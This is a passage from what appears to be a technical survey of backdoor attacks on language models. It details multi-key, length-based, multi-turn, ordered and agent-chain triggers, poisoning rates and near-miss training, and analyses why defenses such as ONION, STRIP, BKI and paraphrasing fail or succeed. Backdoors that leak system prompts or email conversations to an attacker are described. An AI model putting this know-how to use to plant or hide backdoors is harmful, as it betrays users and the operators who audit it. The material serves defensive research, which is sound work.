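Many prompts for language models come in separate parts, unlike the reviews and posts that SOS targets. A prompt may contain an instruction and a text to work on, a conversation has many messages, and an agent reads a new web page or file at each step. Several groups have built backdoors with a key in each part, and one group used the length of the prompt as a key. A defense that alters or examines one part at a time may never process the whole trigger at once.

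### One key in the instruction, one in the input

The Composite Backdoor Attack of Huang and colleagues is the simplest case. They used Emotion, a dataset of short messages, each expressing one of six emotions. The backdoored model answers "joy" when the instruction contains "instantly" and the message contains "frankly". As noted earlier, LLaMA-7B reached an ASR of 100% and an FTR of at most 2.06% with 3% of the training data poisoned.

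That 3% covers only examples with the full trigger. Huang and colleagues also trained on five sets of near misses, each as large as the poisoned set. Two sets had one key alone, and the other three had both keys in the instruction, both keys in the message, or the two keys swapped. Emotion has 16,000 training messages, so the attack used 480 examples with the trigger and 2,400 near misses, which together equal 18% of the original data.

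The near misses turn the two words into a conjunctive trigger. The table shows how often LLaMA-7B gave the attacker's label at 10% poisoning.

| Test input | No near misses | Near misses with one key | All five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trigger | 100% | 99.97% | 99.93% |
| Instruction key alone | 1.86% | 2.37% | 1.42% |
| Message key alone | 99.96% | 2.61% | 1.66% |
| Both keys in the instruction | 95.22% | 44.25% | 1.42% |
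| Both keys in the message | 100% | 22.62% | 1.74% |
| Keys swapped | 93.95% | 3.01% | 1.23% |

Without near misses in training, "frankly" alone was enough to trigger the backdoor. It fired 93.83% of the time even when "frankly" appeared without "instantly" in the instruction, where the word had never appeared during training. Training on near misses with only one of the words made the backdoor require both, but not in different parts of the prompt. Near misses with the words in the wrong places were needed to add that requirement.

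With less poisoned training data, the backdoor fired more often on an incomplete trigger. At 1% poisoning, another model, GPT-J-6B, had an ASR of 81.50% and fired on 32.94% of inputs with only the instruction key. At 3%, the ASR rose to 96.17% and the false trigger rate fell to 3.44%. Halving the number of near misses at 3% poisoning raised the false trigger rate to 35.11%.

Poisoning more of the training data did not always strengthen the attack. The ASR of LLaMA-30B was 96.53% at 3% poisoning, 50.27% at 5% and 100% at 10%. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model sometimes overlearns the near misses and takes the keys as a sign to behave normally. They also conclude that larger models need a higher poisoning rate, since LLaMA-7B, 13B and 30B needed about 3%, 5% and 10%, but three models are weak evidence for a trend when ASR varies this much.

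### Defenses that check part of a prompt

Splitting the keys between the instruction and the message makes each part of the prompt look less odd. Putting both keys in an Emotion message raised its perplexity by 1,294 on average, compared with 572 for one key. But this advantage disappears if a filter scores the whole prompt together. Split keys then raised perplexity by 27, compared with 31 for two keys in the instruction and 22 for two in the message.

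ONION, which deletes words that make a text less fluent, removed none of the instruction keys and 12.10% of the message keys. Losing either key should break the trigger, so ONION would have stopped about one attack in eight. IMBERT, which removes the words the model attends to most, left the attack success rate above 95%. Huang and colleagues suggest that attention scores are less informative about a model trained to predict the next word than about an ordinary text classifier. Neither result shows what happens when a key is lost, because both defenses left most keys in place.

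Huang and colleagues also adapted STRIP to models that answer questions about pictures. The trigger combined a red patch in the center of the picture with the word "perhaps" in the question. They overlaid 100 clean pictures on the incoming picture, one at a time, and left the question unchanged. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of clean inputs, STRIP caught fewer than 30% of triggered ones.

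Huang and colleagues attribute this backdoor's escape from STRIP to the model's answers on clean inputs, which were stable too. The source-specific image triggers, by contrast, escaped because blending damaged one of their keys. A model asked about the weather in a picture tended to repeat its answer even when the overlaid pictures showed no weather. STRIP works only if clean answers vary, so a backdoor with the patch as its only key might have escaped as well. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the AND condition protected the trigger. Huang and colleagues propose choosing overlays that relate to the question, which should make clean answers vary more.

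An image-only test can also leave the more important part of the trigger unchanged. The patch alone almost never set off the backdoor, but in some of the models the word alone did so in over 60% of cases. For those models, STRIP altered the patch but not the word.

### Length as a key

The length of an input can serve as a backdoor trigger, and a filter can't delete length as it would a suspicious word. Language models receive information about each token's position, and Wen and colleagues showed that a model can learn to misbehave once its input reaches a certain length, such as 90 tokens.

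To find out what the model was responding to, the researchers gave it inputs of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers. With normal positions, the model gave the attacker's label to 24.2% of these inputs, which is about how often that label was correct. Doubling the spacing between positions raised the figure to 81.7%, and tripling it raised the figure to 100%. Shifting all the positions by the same amount had no effect, nor did adding padding that the model ignores. The model therefore responds to the distances between the tokens it reads.

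These distances change gradually from one length to the next, so the trigger has no sharp cutoff. One backdoor, designed to reveal the operator's hidden instructions once the input reaches 64 tokens, leaked them 15% of the time at 60 tokens, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67.

Wen and colleagues then made the trigger require both the rare token "cf" at the start of the input and a minimum length. They trained on 3,000 clean examples and 300 each with only the token, only the length, or both. Despite the examples that met only one condition, the model began to misbehave on inputs that started with "cf" but were too short. A rare token is a much clearer signal than a gradual change in length, so the model gave it more weight.

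They fixed this by training on more near misses with lengths close to the threshold. The backdoor then stayed near the clean baseline below the threshold, even with "cf" present, and activated reliably above it. This kind of training can also weaken an attack. Wen and colleagues found that, for triggers that used length alone, it made the threshold sharper but lowered the peak ASR at lengths that had previously worked reliably.

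### Added text can complete a trigger

Wen and colleagues tested defenses only against backdoors triggered by length alone, so any conclusion about the combined trigger is an inference.

This version of STRIP makes 15 copies of an input, mixes each with random clean passages that add about 60 tokens, and measures the entropy of the answer's first token across the copies. The table gives the average entropy for a model whose backdoor fires at 90 tokens or more.

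| Input length | Approximate length after mixing | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 tokens | 85–94 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 35–44 | 95–104 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 45–54 | 105–114 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 55–64 | 115–124 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 65–70 | 125–130 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

None of these inputs is long enough to set off the backdoor before mixing. The added passages push them over the length threshold, and nearly all the altered copies then get the attacker's label. The resulting near-zero entropy on harmless text is a useful warning for someone auditing the model, but a false alarm for someone filtering inputs, because the model would have handled the original text normally. Clean inputs of 65 tokens are also unsuitable for setting the entropy threshold, because their entropy is about as low as that of triggered inputs.

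Added text can also push an input past the length that triggers the backdoor. Suppose a backdoor fires only between 90 and 110 tokens, and mixing adds 60. A triggered input of 100 tokens grows to 160, so the backdoor doesn't fire in the copies and STRIP passes the input. A harmless input of 40 tokens grows to 100, so the backdoor fires in every copy and STRIP flags the input. Wen and colleagues warn that triggers with a narrow window could escape detection this way, but give no measurements.

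If a trigger requires the input to start with "cf" and reach a minimum length, the effect of adding text would depend on where it is placed. Adding passages before "cf" would break the trigger, because the input would no longer start with that token. Passages added at the end would leave "cf" in place and could complete a partial trigger by making a short input long enough.

Deleting words shortens the input instead. At its most aggressive setting, ONION cut the average input from 100.0 tokens to 89.9 and the ASR from 100% to 90.5%. Wen and colleagues treat this as an accident, since ONION had no suspicious word to find. ONION should do better against the combined trigger, because "cf" is the kind of word it was designed to remove. The combined trigger fails if either condition is disrupted, so adding a conspicuous token to a length condition makes the trigger more precise but easier to break.

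A defender who suspects a length condition can test for it by writing similar texts at controlled lengths and watching for a sudden change in the model's behavior, as Wen and colleagues suggest.

Conversations get longer through normal use, without anyone trying to lengthen them. In another experiment, the planted behavior was a request to email the conversation to the attacker. The model produced a correct leak in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens, 37% of those with 500 to 700 tokens, and 75% of those with more than 700. There were only 32 conversations in the longest group, and the user did not enter a trigger phrase in any of them.

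### Keys in separate messages

An attacker can also put the keys in different messages of a conversation. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models to refuse an ordinary request when the user's first two messages each contained a key. They tried three kinds of keys: the rare tokens "bb" and "cf", the names "John:" and "Jeff:" in front of the messages, and strings found by an optimization program. The training data included near misses with only one key.

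With rare tokens and 5% poisoning, Mistral-7B refused 99.05% of the time when both keys were present and at most 3.03% when only one was. Llama-3-8B refused 74.98% of the time with both keys, about 38% with one and 35.53% with none, so most of its refusals with one key were general over-refusal. At 20% poisoning, Llama-3-8B refused 99.74% of the time with both keys, 8% to 17% with one and 3.85% with none.

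Tong and colleagues also found that swapping the two names in Mistral's conversations made almost no difference, but moving the second name from the second message to the third lowered the ASR from 97.58% to 54.37% at 5% poisoning. They attribute the drop to the model retaining less information from earlier messages. Using the *first* key twice sometimes triggered the backdoor as well. With rare tokens at 20% poisoning, it did so 73.77% of the time, compared with 99.22% for both keys. With names, it did so less than 0.3% of the time. The near misses had never included two copies of one key, and the model seems to have partly learned to count unusual tokens instead of recognizing both keys.

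If each key is in a different message, no single message can activate a backdoor that requires all of them. A detector that runs each message through the model separately would get only normal answers, however many altered copies it made. A filter such as ONION can still remove a key that looks odd by itself, because the filter doesn't depend on the backdoor firing.

The table gives the ASR of Tong and colleagues' attacks before and after three defenses, averaged over both models and three poisoning rates.

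| Keys | No defense | ONION | BKI | Decayed contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 93% | 18% | 94% | 16% |
| Names | 84% | 52% | 84% | 13% |
| Optimized strings | 84% | 16% | 84% | 8% |

ONION worked well on odd strings but much less well on names, just as it had worked less well on the common words of SOS. BKI (Backdoor Keyword Identification), which removes the words that most affect the model's internal state, had almost no effect. Tong and colleagues explain that the words in a distributed trigger matter only in combination.

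That explanation fits a test that covers only one message. If the test covers the whole conversation, removing either key from an exact AND should stop the refusal, so each key should have a large effect. Tong and colleagues describe BKI as scoring the words within a message, which may be why it missed this effect. Its failure is therefore poor evidence that a test on whole conversations would also fail.

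### What it costs to check a conversation

ONION and BKI run a model once for every word they examine. For N training conversations with U user messages of M tokens each, this takes about

N × U × M

runs. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, cleaning the training data this way would have taken about six times as long as the fine-tuning itself, so they used both defenses only on incoming conversations. Their abstract describes the cost as exponential in the length of the input, but the formula is a simple product. Doubling the number of messages doubles the number of runs.

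Checking a conversation of ten 100-word messages takes about 1,000 runs. If the model has to process the entire conversation in each run, it processes about a million words in total, and this total grows with the square of the conversation's length. Repeating the check after every new message takes even more computation.

Deleting one whole message at a time would need only ten runs. If the keys are in two different messages, deleting either message breaks the trigger and changes the answer. But many clean answers would change too, since a request such as "make it shorter" can't be understood without the message before it. The method could therefore raise many false alarms.

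The timing of rewording also matters. Suppose rewording leaves each of two keys intact independently with probability 0.5, and the backdoor can fire on any later answer. If the operator rewords each message once and keeps the new version, the trigger survives with probability 0.25. If the operator instead rewords the whole original history for each answer, the trigger can survive each time, and over four answers it fires at least once with probability 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. Repeated rewording is therefore worse at disrupting the trigger, although the changing answers could help an instability test detect it.

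### Changing how the model chooses its words

Decayed contrastive decoding, which Tong and colleagues developed, avoids these costs by leaving the conversation alone. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer can give its own prediction of the next token. At each step, the defense looks at the last eight layers and picks the one whose prediction differs most from the final one. It then scores each possible token x by

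log p_final(x) − log p_intermediate(x).

The subtraction penalizes tokens that the intermediate layer already favors. If that layer already makes the planted refusal likely, the subtraction cancels much of the refusal's advantage. Tong and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture, and warn that the defense may fail if it uses a layer where the backdoor's answer hasn't yet formed.

Applying the correction throughout an answer made clean answers worse, so Tong and colleagues weaken it as the answer gets longer. The first few tokens matter most because a model that has begun to answer helpfully tends to continue.

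The defense left an ASR between 0.35% and 31.52%, depending on the model, the keys and the poisoning rate. Its results were less consistent than ONION's on Mistral with rare tokens, where ONION left at most 1.73%, but it was far better than ONION against names. It needs no extra model runs. Tong and colleagues found only a slight loss of quality on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations.

This defense disrupts the backdoor without revealing it, and it needs access to the model's layers. The tests also used a fixed refusal sentence, which favors a method that acts mainly on the start of an answer. A backdoor that takes effect only after several normal sentences might be harder to stop.

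### Keys that must come in order

The order of the keys made little difference to most of Tong and colleagues' backdoors. *System Prompt Hijacking via Permutation Triggers in LLM Supply Chains* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the order part of the trigger. Its attack, SHIP, makes a model ignore its system prompt, the instructions a company uses to limit what the model may do. For instance, a mathematics tutor refuses to give gardening advice unless the user's message contains "for", "to" and "how" in that order. All the keys are in one message, with any number of other words between them.

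Order greatly increases the number of possible near misses. For n different keys, an attacker who wanted to cover every wrong order and every incomplete selection would need

(n! − 1) + Σ C(n, k) k!, summed from k = 1 to n − 1,

kinds of examples. This is 63 for four keys and 109,599 for eight. Yan and colleagues cover only keys appearing alone, sequences with one key missing, and pairs in the wrong order. That takes n(n − 1)/2 + 2n kinds, or 14 for four keys and 44 for eight, and they expect the model to generalize to the rest.

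In one test, the false trigger rate was 87.27% without near misses, 21.70% with near misses that had missing keys, and 10.12% with near misses that had keys in the wrong order. Using both kinds reduced it to zero without lowering the attack success rate.

This FTR covers only incomplete or misordered triggers, but common words can also form the full trigger by accident. The sentence "I'm looking for a way to learn how to draw" contains "for", "to" and "how" in the right order, so by Yan and colleagues' definition it should set off the backdoor. Rarer keys avoid this problem but are easier for a filter to detect.

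Later training on clean data can make a backdoor less precise without removing it. After a company fine-tuned the backdoored models to stay on topic, the FTR of the four-key trigger rose from 0.43% to 22.17% in Phi-3-mini but stayed at zero in Gemma-7B. Yan and colleagues suggest that the shortcut "always answer" is easier to retain than the rules about when not to use it. The ASR remained above 80% in all five models.

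If a trigger requires its keys to appear in a certain order, a defender can also break it by moving them. If a rewording put four keys in a random order, the chance of getting the right order would be 1 in 24. Defenses that delete or change text in place don't use this weakness. Yan and colleagues report that two of them, RA-LLM and SmoothLLM, detected as few as 2.45% of long triggered inputs, though typical results may be better. As calculated earlier, voting across altered copies can help a short trigger survive.

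*From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) later tested detectors on SHIP with the keys "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az". The table compares the results with those for a backdoor whose single trigger word, "SUDO", makes the model answer harmful requests. Each figure is the share of triggered inputs the detector caught while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones.

| Detector | "SUDO" | SHIP |
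|---|---|---|
| ONION, used as a detector | 7.8% | 9.7% |
| BEAT | 100% | 0.5% |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | 10.0% | 1.1% |

ONION did about equally badly on both, so the number of keys can't explain its failure. BEAT adds a harmful question to the incoming text and checks whether the model stops refusing it. This leaves all the keys in place, so requiring them together should not by itself defeat BEAT. It more likely failed because SHIP removes limits on the topic of an answer, whereas BEAT checks for lost refusals of harmful questions. Chain-of-Scrutiny, which compares a model's answer with its reasoning, also did poorly on both.

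Shen and colleagues had more success by getting the poisoned model to generate its own trigger. They trained it to reconstruct questions from answers, then rewarded it for generating triggers that worked on sample prompts. A second model checked incoming prompts for the recovered trigger and caught 98.38% of SHIP inputs at the same false alarm rate. The defender doesn't have to search blindly for the four words, because the first model was trained on data where they appear together. But the defender needs that poisoned training data and must know what kind of misbehavior to look for.

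### Keys that an agent meets one at a time

An agent gives the attacker another place for keys, because it reads pages that the user never sees. *Chain-of-Trigger* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) backdoored shopping agents to choose the most expensive item instead of the one the user wanted. The first key is the rare token "tq" in the user's request. It leads the agent to a page with the second key, and when the agent acts on that key, it reaches a page with the third. Both later keys are text already on the shop's pages.

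The near misses were chains with a missing key and chains in the wrong order, and the agent learned to go back a step in both cases. Across four text models and 393 test runs, each step of the full chain worked at least 95% of the time, and no partial chain set off the malicious action more than 4% of the time. The full chain succeeds less often than any single step because every step has to work. If the steps fail independently, Llama-3.1-8B's rates of 99%, 98% and 95% give about a 92% chance of completing all three.

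A filter that checks only the user's request can still break the chain by removing "tq", but one that checks only web pages would find ordinary shop text. To detect the trigger from the agent's behavior, a defender has to rerun several steps with one observation changed. This is slow and may be impractical where actions such as purchases have real effects.

The near-miss training also hides the backdoor when someone disturbs the agent, because the agent usually steps back and returns to the user's task if a page lacks the expected key. Qiu and colleagues tested this kind of resilience by replacing the first page with an empty response. AgentEvol-7B, which had already been trained for this shop, completed 78% of its tasks with the backdoor and 55% after similar training on clean data alone. But Qwen3-8B, which had no earlier training for the shop, completed 10% with the backdoor and 22% with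 clean training. A perturbation that breaks the trigger can therefore make some compromised agents look more reliable than clean ones.

Qiu and colleagues' main experiments don't include a defense, so the chain's resistance to filters is still only inferred. They also extended the attack to an agent that reads images, but those results are less clear, because one table gives an attack success rate of 100% for the third step and another gives 75%.

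*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) uses a small program outside the model to recognize the combination of keys, a task the backdoors described so far leave to the model. The program counts the different trigger words a user has entered during a conversation and passes the model a hidden token for the current stage. As the count rises, the model's reasoning gets worse, and at the last stage its answers become wrong too.

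This program behaves like an m-of-n rule that keeps its count between messages. If rewording removes a trigger word before it reaches the program, the count doesn't change and the user can enter the word again. If each word survives with probability q, reaching a count of m takes m/q attempts on average, or eight when m is 4 and q is 0.5. Disrupting individual messages would therefore delay the attack without stopping it. However, the attacker must control the software that handles the model's input, and a defender can inspect that software.

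## Paraphrasing against lexical, syntactic and semantic triggers

A filter such as ONION must identify suspicious words, which is difficult when the trigger is made of ordinary words. Paraphrasing avoids this problem by rewriting the whole input. A common variant is back-translation, which translates the text into another language and then back.

An operator can use paraphrasing to disrupt a trigger, by having the model answer only the paraphrase, or to test for instability, by comparing the model's answers to the original and the paraphrase. Both uses require a paraphrase that breaks the trigger but preserves the request.

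### One prompt with three kinds of key

A key can be lexical (an exact word or string), syntactic (the way a sentence is built) or semantic (something the text says or is about). Take an invented, harmless backdoor that makes a model answer in rhyme when three conditions hold: the prompt contains the word "kindly", it opens with a subordinate clause, and it gives the year as 2027. This prompt meets all three:

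"As we are now in 2027, could you kindly suggest vegetables for a shady balcony?"

Here is what four reasonable rewrites do to the keys.

| Rewrite | Word | Structure | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it is now 2027, could you please recommend vegetables for a shaded balcony? | lost | kept | kept |
| Could you kindly suggest vegetables for a shady balcony, as we are now in 2027? | kept | lost | kept |
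| It's 2027. Which vegetables grow well on a balcony with little sun? | lost | lost | kept |
| Which vegetables grow well on a shady balcony? | lost | lost | lost |

Under an exact AND, none of the four gets a rhyme. If any one key were enough, the first three would.

The year lasts longest because a paraphraser has no synonym for a number. It disappears only in the last rewrite, which drops it as padding. An attacker can prevent this by choosing a fact that the request depends on. For example, a paraphraser can't remove the year from "Which public holidays fall on a Monday in 2027?" without changing the question.

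### Keys of one kind fail together

Two word keys are in danger from the same rewrites, and so are two structural keys. This makes the assumption of independent keys especially unreliable for paraphrasing. Suppose that half of a paraphraser's rewrites mostly swap words and the other half mostly rearrange sentences. A word key survives swapping with probability 0.1 and rearranging with probability 0.95. For a structural key, the two figures are the other way round. Each key on its own then survives 52.5% of the time, but pairs behave very differently:

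| Trigger | Survival rate |
|---|---|
| One key of either kind | 0.53 |
| Two word keys | 0.46 |
| Two keys, if they failed independently | 0.28 |
| One word key and one structural key | 0.10 |

Adding a second trigger word makes a backdoor only slightly more fragile, because paraphrases that keep the first word usually keep the second. Combining different kinds of triggers (lexical, syntactic or semantic) makes it much more fragile, because nearly every paraphrase removes at least one of them.

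A trigger that requires every key can't survive paraphrasing more often than its least durable key, whatever types of keys it combines. The word "kindly" has a survival rate of 0.53, and adding a year that survives every rewrite makes the trigger more specific but leaves that rate unchanged.

### Early tests on text classifiers

Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, used a sentence structure as the trigger. They rewrote reviews to put a subordinate clause first, turning "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." Only 0.01% of the film reviews in the training set had this structure.

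They then tried two rewriting defenses. One used Google's translation service to translate each review into Chinese and back. The other, designed against this attack, used a paraphrasing network to force each review into a very common structure, a subject followed by a predicate. The table gives the ASR on film reviews for the language model BERT.

| Trigger | No rewriting | Back-translation | Common structure |
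|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 49.9% | 58.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 53.8% | 66.4% |
| Sentence structure | 98.2% | 91.6% | 62.0% |

Back-translation halved the ASR of the two inserted triggers and barely affected the syntactic trigger. The rare word still worked half the time, probably because translators copy meaningless strings such as "cf" unchanged. An exact word is therefore not always the most fragile trigger. A backdoor that required both the rare word and the syntactic structure should have had an ASR of about 50% at most after back-translation, but this is an inference, since these experiments used each trigger separately.

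Back-translation cut a clean model's accuracy on ordinary reviews from 92.2% to 85.1%, and paraphrasing into a common syntactic structure cut it to 82.0%. Qi and colleagues concede that these losses make the defenses impractical.

Their figures also show that back-translation would have done badly as an instability test for the structural trigger. In that model, accuracy on clean reviews fell by 10.3 points, so at least 10.3% of them changed label, while no more than 8.4% of the triggered reviews lost the attacker's label. A test that flags reviews whose label changes would therefore have flagged a larger share of clean reviews than of triggered ones. For the rare word, the same test would have flagged half the triggered reviews and at least 6% of the clean ones.

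*Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) tested back-translation through French against a rare trigger phrase. On film reviews, it cut the ASR from 100% to 42.2% and accuracy from 95.3% to 85.8%. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the ASR fell to 22.5% and accuracy fell from 84.3% to 79.2%. Paraphrasing the training data lowered the ASR further, to 35.2% on the reviews and 13.4% on the second task, with slightly higher accuracy than back-translation. Only a defender who trains the model can use this method.

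*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reports an ASR above 90% for StyleBkd, an attack that rewrites text in the style of the Bible or poetry. Such a figure can overstate the backdoor's effect, because an odd style may confuse even a classifier that has no backdoor. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) therefore subtracts the ASR of a clean model on the same rewritten texts. On one hate-speech dataset, the difference for a style attack was about 1%. If a paraphraser lowered the ASR there, it would mostly be reducing this confusion rather than disrupting a backdoor.

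### Searching for a rewrite that works

The instability test ParaFuzz uses ChatGPT to paraphrase inputs, but a plain request to paraphrase often leaves the trigger in place. Yan and colleagues therefore borrowed fuzzing from software testing, where a program mutates inputs at random and keeps the ones that expose new behavior.

Every request starts with "Paraphrase these sentences and make them", and the search varies the ending. It scores each version on validation examples and keeps those that raise the detection score or catch an example that earlier versions missed. One resulting ending was "gossiping like a school girl". It turned a mock-biblical film review into chatty modern English, and the classifier's label changed from positive back to negative.

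ParaFuzz's search needs triggered examples, which the defender doesn't have, so a separate tool makes substitutes by reconstructing a string that produces the attacker's label. The reconstructed strings differed a lot from the real triggers, but the requests tuned on the substitutes still worked. ParaFuzz averaged an F1 score of 90.1%, compared with 80.3% for ONION and 11.9% for RAP.

In one paraphrasing failure, the trigger phrase "mostly fixer embodiment conscience" came before a review praising some notebooks. ChatGPT treated the phrase as part of the review and wrote "Nice little book, mostly for fixing your conscience," which kept only "mostly" and "conscience." This would have broken an exact AND trigger, which requires all four words, but might not have broken one that requires only some of them.

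None of this work tested a trigger trained to require all its keys. The rewriting step should work well against such a trigger, since removing a single key is enough to disable it. The reconstruction step could fail, because a strict trigger is harder to reconstruct, as BELT showed for images. Without usable substitutes, a defender would again have to guess how to word the request.

### Rewriting prompts for larger models

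These results come from small classifiers and from translation and paraphrasing tools that are several years old. Hou, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger*, repeated the two *Hidden Killer* defenses on Qwen2-72B and two Llama 3 models. They also added their own trigger, which combines the opening clause with the subjunctive mood, as in "If I were to do it". The table shows the ASR on film reviews, averaged over the three models.

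| Trigger | No rewriting | Back-translation | Common structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 56% | 76% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 77% | 90% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 54% | 67% |
| Structure and mood | 100% | 81% | 82% |

Back-translation weakened the structural trigger far more than it had in 2021. This may be because newer translation systems rearrange sentences more freely, but the attacked models also differed. Back-translation lowered a clean model's accuracy by only 0.5 to 3.3 points.

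The two-key trigger seems to withstand paraphrasing because it isn't conjunctive. Hou and colleagues trained on reviews that contained both keys but intended either key to work alone. With only the subjunctive mood present, the ASR was still 87% to 89%. They didn't report results for the structure alone, and the subjunctive tends to come with an "if" clause, so the test may not fully separate the keys. If the backdoor had required both keys, it could hardly have survived paraphrasing better than the structure did, which would limit it to about 54% and 67%. This is an inference from results for separate triggers.

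Even as an any-key trigger, it was less impressive than the paper suggests. A fixed sentence, "no cross, no crown", survived better in four of the six comparisons. The subjunctive can also change a review's meaning. A complaint that the action is "unusually tame" became a remark about how the film might have been if the action weren't tame. Since the attacker's label was "positive", some of the ASR may come from softened criticism. The paper gives no figure for a clean model on the same rewritten reviews.

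Tests from 2025 and 2026 cover more kinds of model, though not in much depth. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* gives one example in which Qwen2.5-72B paraphrased a question about algorithm design but left the trigger, an emoji, in place, and the backdoor still fired. One example isn't enough to estimate how often triggers survive paraphrasing, but it is consistent with the idea that paraphrasing models copy what they can't restate.

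A rewrite can also break a trigger by moving it. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) studies models that seem to have unlearned certain books but recall them when a prompt begins with "current year: 2025". Rewording or abbreviating the phrase weakened the backdoor only slightly. Putting unrelated tokens in front of it weakened the backdoor more, and a score for the backdoor's effect dropped from 42 with three tokens to 28 with seven. The attack relies on attention sinks, the first few tokens of a prompt, which language models attend to heavily whatever they contain. A paraphraser that added a greeting at the start might therefore weaken this backdoor more than one that reworded the year.

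By contrast, in the experiments that cut "Current year: 2024" into fragments, Li and colleagues found that moving the trigger to the start, middle or end of a prompt made little difference. Backdoors with almost the same wording can therefore have different weak points, which the defender cannot know in advance.

### Triggers built to survive rewording

An attacker who expects paraphrasing can teach a model a family of triggers instead of one string. Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) did this in *AdvBDGen* for chat models trained on human preferences. A generator rewords each prompt slightly differently while keeping its meaning, and the rewording is the trigger. The attack relies on large models picking up patterns that small ones miss, so a trigger can be inconspicuous and still learnable. With 3% of the training data poisoned, the attack worked about as well as one that used a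 fixed sentence as its trigger.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested how much variation the backdoor tolerated by sampling 100 new versions of each of 512 prompts. Between 40% and 60% of these versions activated the backdoor, compared with 10% to 20% for a trigger that was just an informal style. An attacker who loses one version can therefore easily find another. But around half of the generator's own variants fail, so a defender's paraphraser, which isn't trained to preserve the trigger, may break it more often.

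The AAAI 2026 version reports that the triggers survived translation into three languages and back. This is weaker evidence for tolerance than it seems, because the fixed trigger sentence, "Now answer the question", survived too. Its meaning is plain, so a good translator returns it nearly unchanged.

The varied triggers had a clearer advantage over a fixed one when the defender had found many triggers and retrained the model to ignore them. They remained far more effective even when the defender knew 1,000 versions. Latent adversarial training, which changes the model rather than the input, worked against both kinds of trigger. It disturbs the model's internal activations during training and teaches it to behave well despite the disturbance.

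*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) shows that attackers can adapt to paraphrasing in prompt injection, a related attack that involves no backdoored model. The attacker hides instructions in a document and needs a system to retrieve it for a user's query. Paraphrasing the query usually lowered the attack's success rate by less than 10 percentage points, although on two datasets the rate dropped to about 44% and 68%. When the attacker prepared the document for several paraphrases at once, the success rate returned to its original level or above. A backdoor trained on several paraphrases of its trigger would plausibly become more robust to paraphrasing in the same way.

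*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an AI agent to devise natural phrases as triggers, such as "fast food", which made a model recommend McDonald's. With 200 poisoned examples, the ASR on Llama-3.1-8B was 96%, and it remained between 71% and 90% after four defenses that retrain, prune or otherwise correct the model. GPT-4, asked to spot poisoned prompts, caught only 5% to 8%. None of these defenses paraphrased the prompts. A faithful paraphrase of a question about fast food would keep the topic but could say "burger chains" instead, and the attack would then still work only if the model had learned the topic and not just the phrase.

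### What tolerance costs the attacker

A trigger that survives paraphrasing has to fire on many different texts, and ordinary users may write some of them. Users almost never type "cf" by accident, but they often ask about fast food, and an auditor who asks a few such questions will notice that the model keeps naming the same restaurant. This doesn't matter to an attacker who wants to influence everyone who asks about fast food, but it defeats one who wants a trigger that nobody else knows.

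Qi and colleagues found that when a trigger is common in normal text, the backdoor works less well and the model gets more ordinary reviews wrong. When they used a sentence structure found in 32% of training reviews as the trigger, BERT's ASR was 88.9% and its clean accuracy was 86.6%. With a structure found in 0.01% of reviews, ASR was 96.9% and clean accuracy was 90.4%. Training on varied triggers can also make a backdoor respond to unintended inputs, as when the names of other politicians set off the backdoor meant for Joe Biden.

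Conjunction can restore the lost specificity. Suppose that two topics each occur in 1% of prompts, independently, and that each survives a paraphrase 95% of the time. A backdoor that requires both topics would fire by accident on one prompt in 10,000, compared with one in 100 for a single topic, and would survive paraphrasing about 90% of the time. A pair of exact words is unlikely to survive that often.

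The backdoor for federal employees who ask about policy, described earlier, has roughly this form. But none of these studies tested a paraphraser against such a trigger, so its durability can only be inferred from how individual semantic keys behave. A paraphraser might also drop the user's job, unless the question depends on it.

### What rewriting costs the operator

The drop in accuracy on film reviews understates the harm paraphrasing does to requests that depend on exact wording. If someone asks a model to proofread a paragraph, the paraphraser may correct the mistakes before the text reaches the model. It can also rename a variable in a program, alter a quotation the user wants checked, or replace a precise legal term with a loose one. The operator could exempt code and quoted text, but an attacker could then put the keys there.

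Rewriting an input can itself supply a key. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) describes an attack triggered by the formal wording that back-translation tends to produce, because translation systems learn largely from news and Wikipedia.

Comparing a chat model's answers is harder than comparing a classifier's labels, because a chat model may answer the same question in different words each time. The operator needs another model, or a rule about refusals or harmful content, to decide whether a difference matters. A planted bias in recommendations could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation.

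Paraphrasing also adds computation. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 200, rewriting the prompt makes the system generate about 1,200 tokens instead of 200. Answering both the original and the rewritten prompt raises this to about 1,400, not counting any comparison of the answers. Agents need more rewriting because text can reach them from several places. In its test of paraphrasing, *MemPoison* (2026) rewrites both the notes an agent is about to store in long-term memory and the queries that later search them.

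## Randomized smoothing and certified limits on triggers

Randomized smoothing mathematically guarantees that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the answer, including changes nobody has tried. Researchers can test filters and paraphrasers only on known attacks. But the smoothing guarantee depends on the size of the trigger, not on how its keys combine.

### A vote over noisy copies

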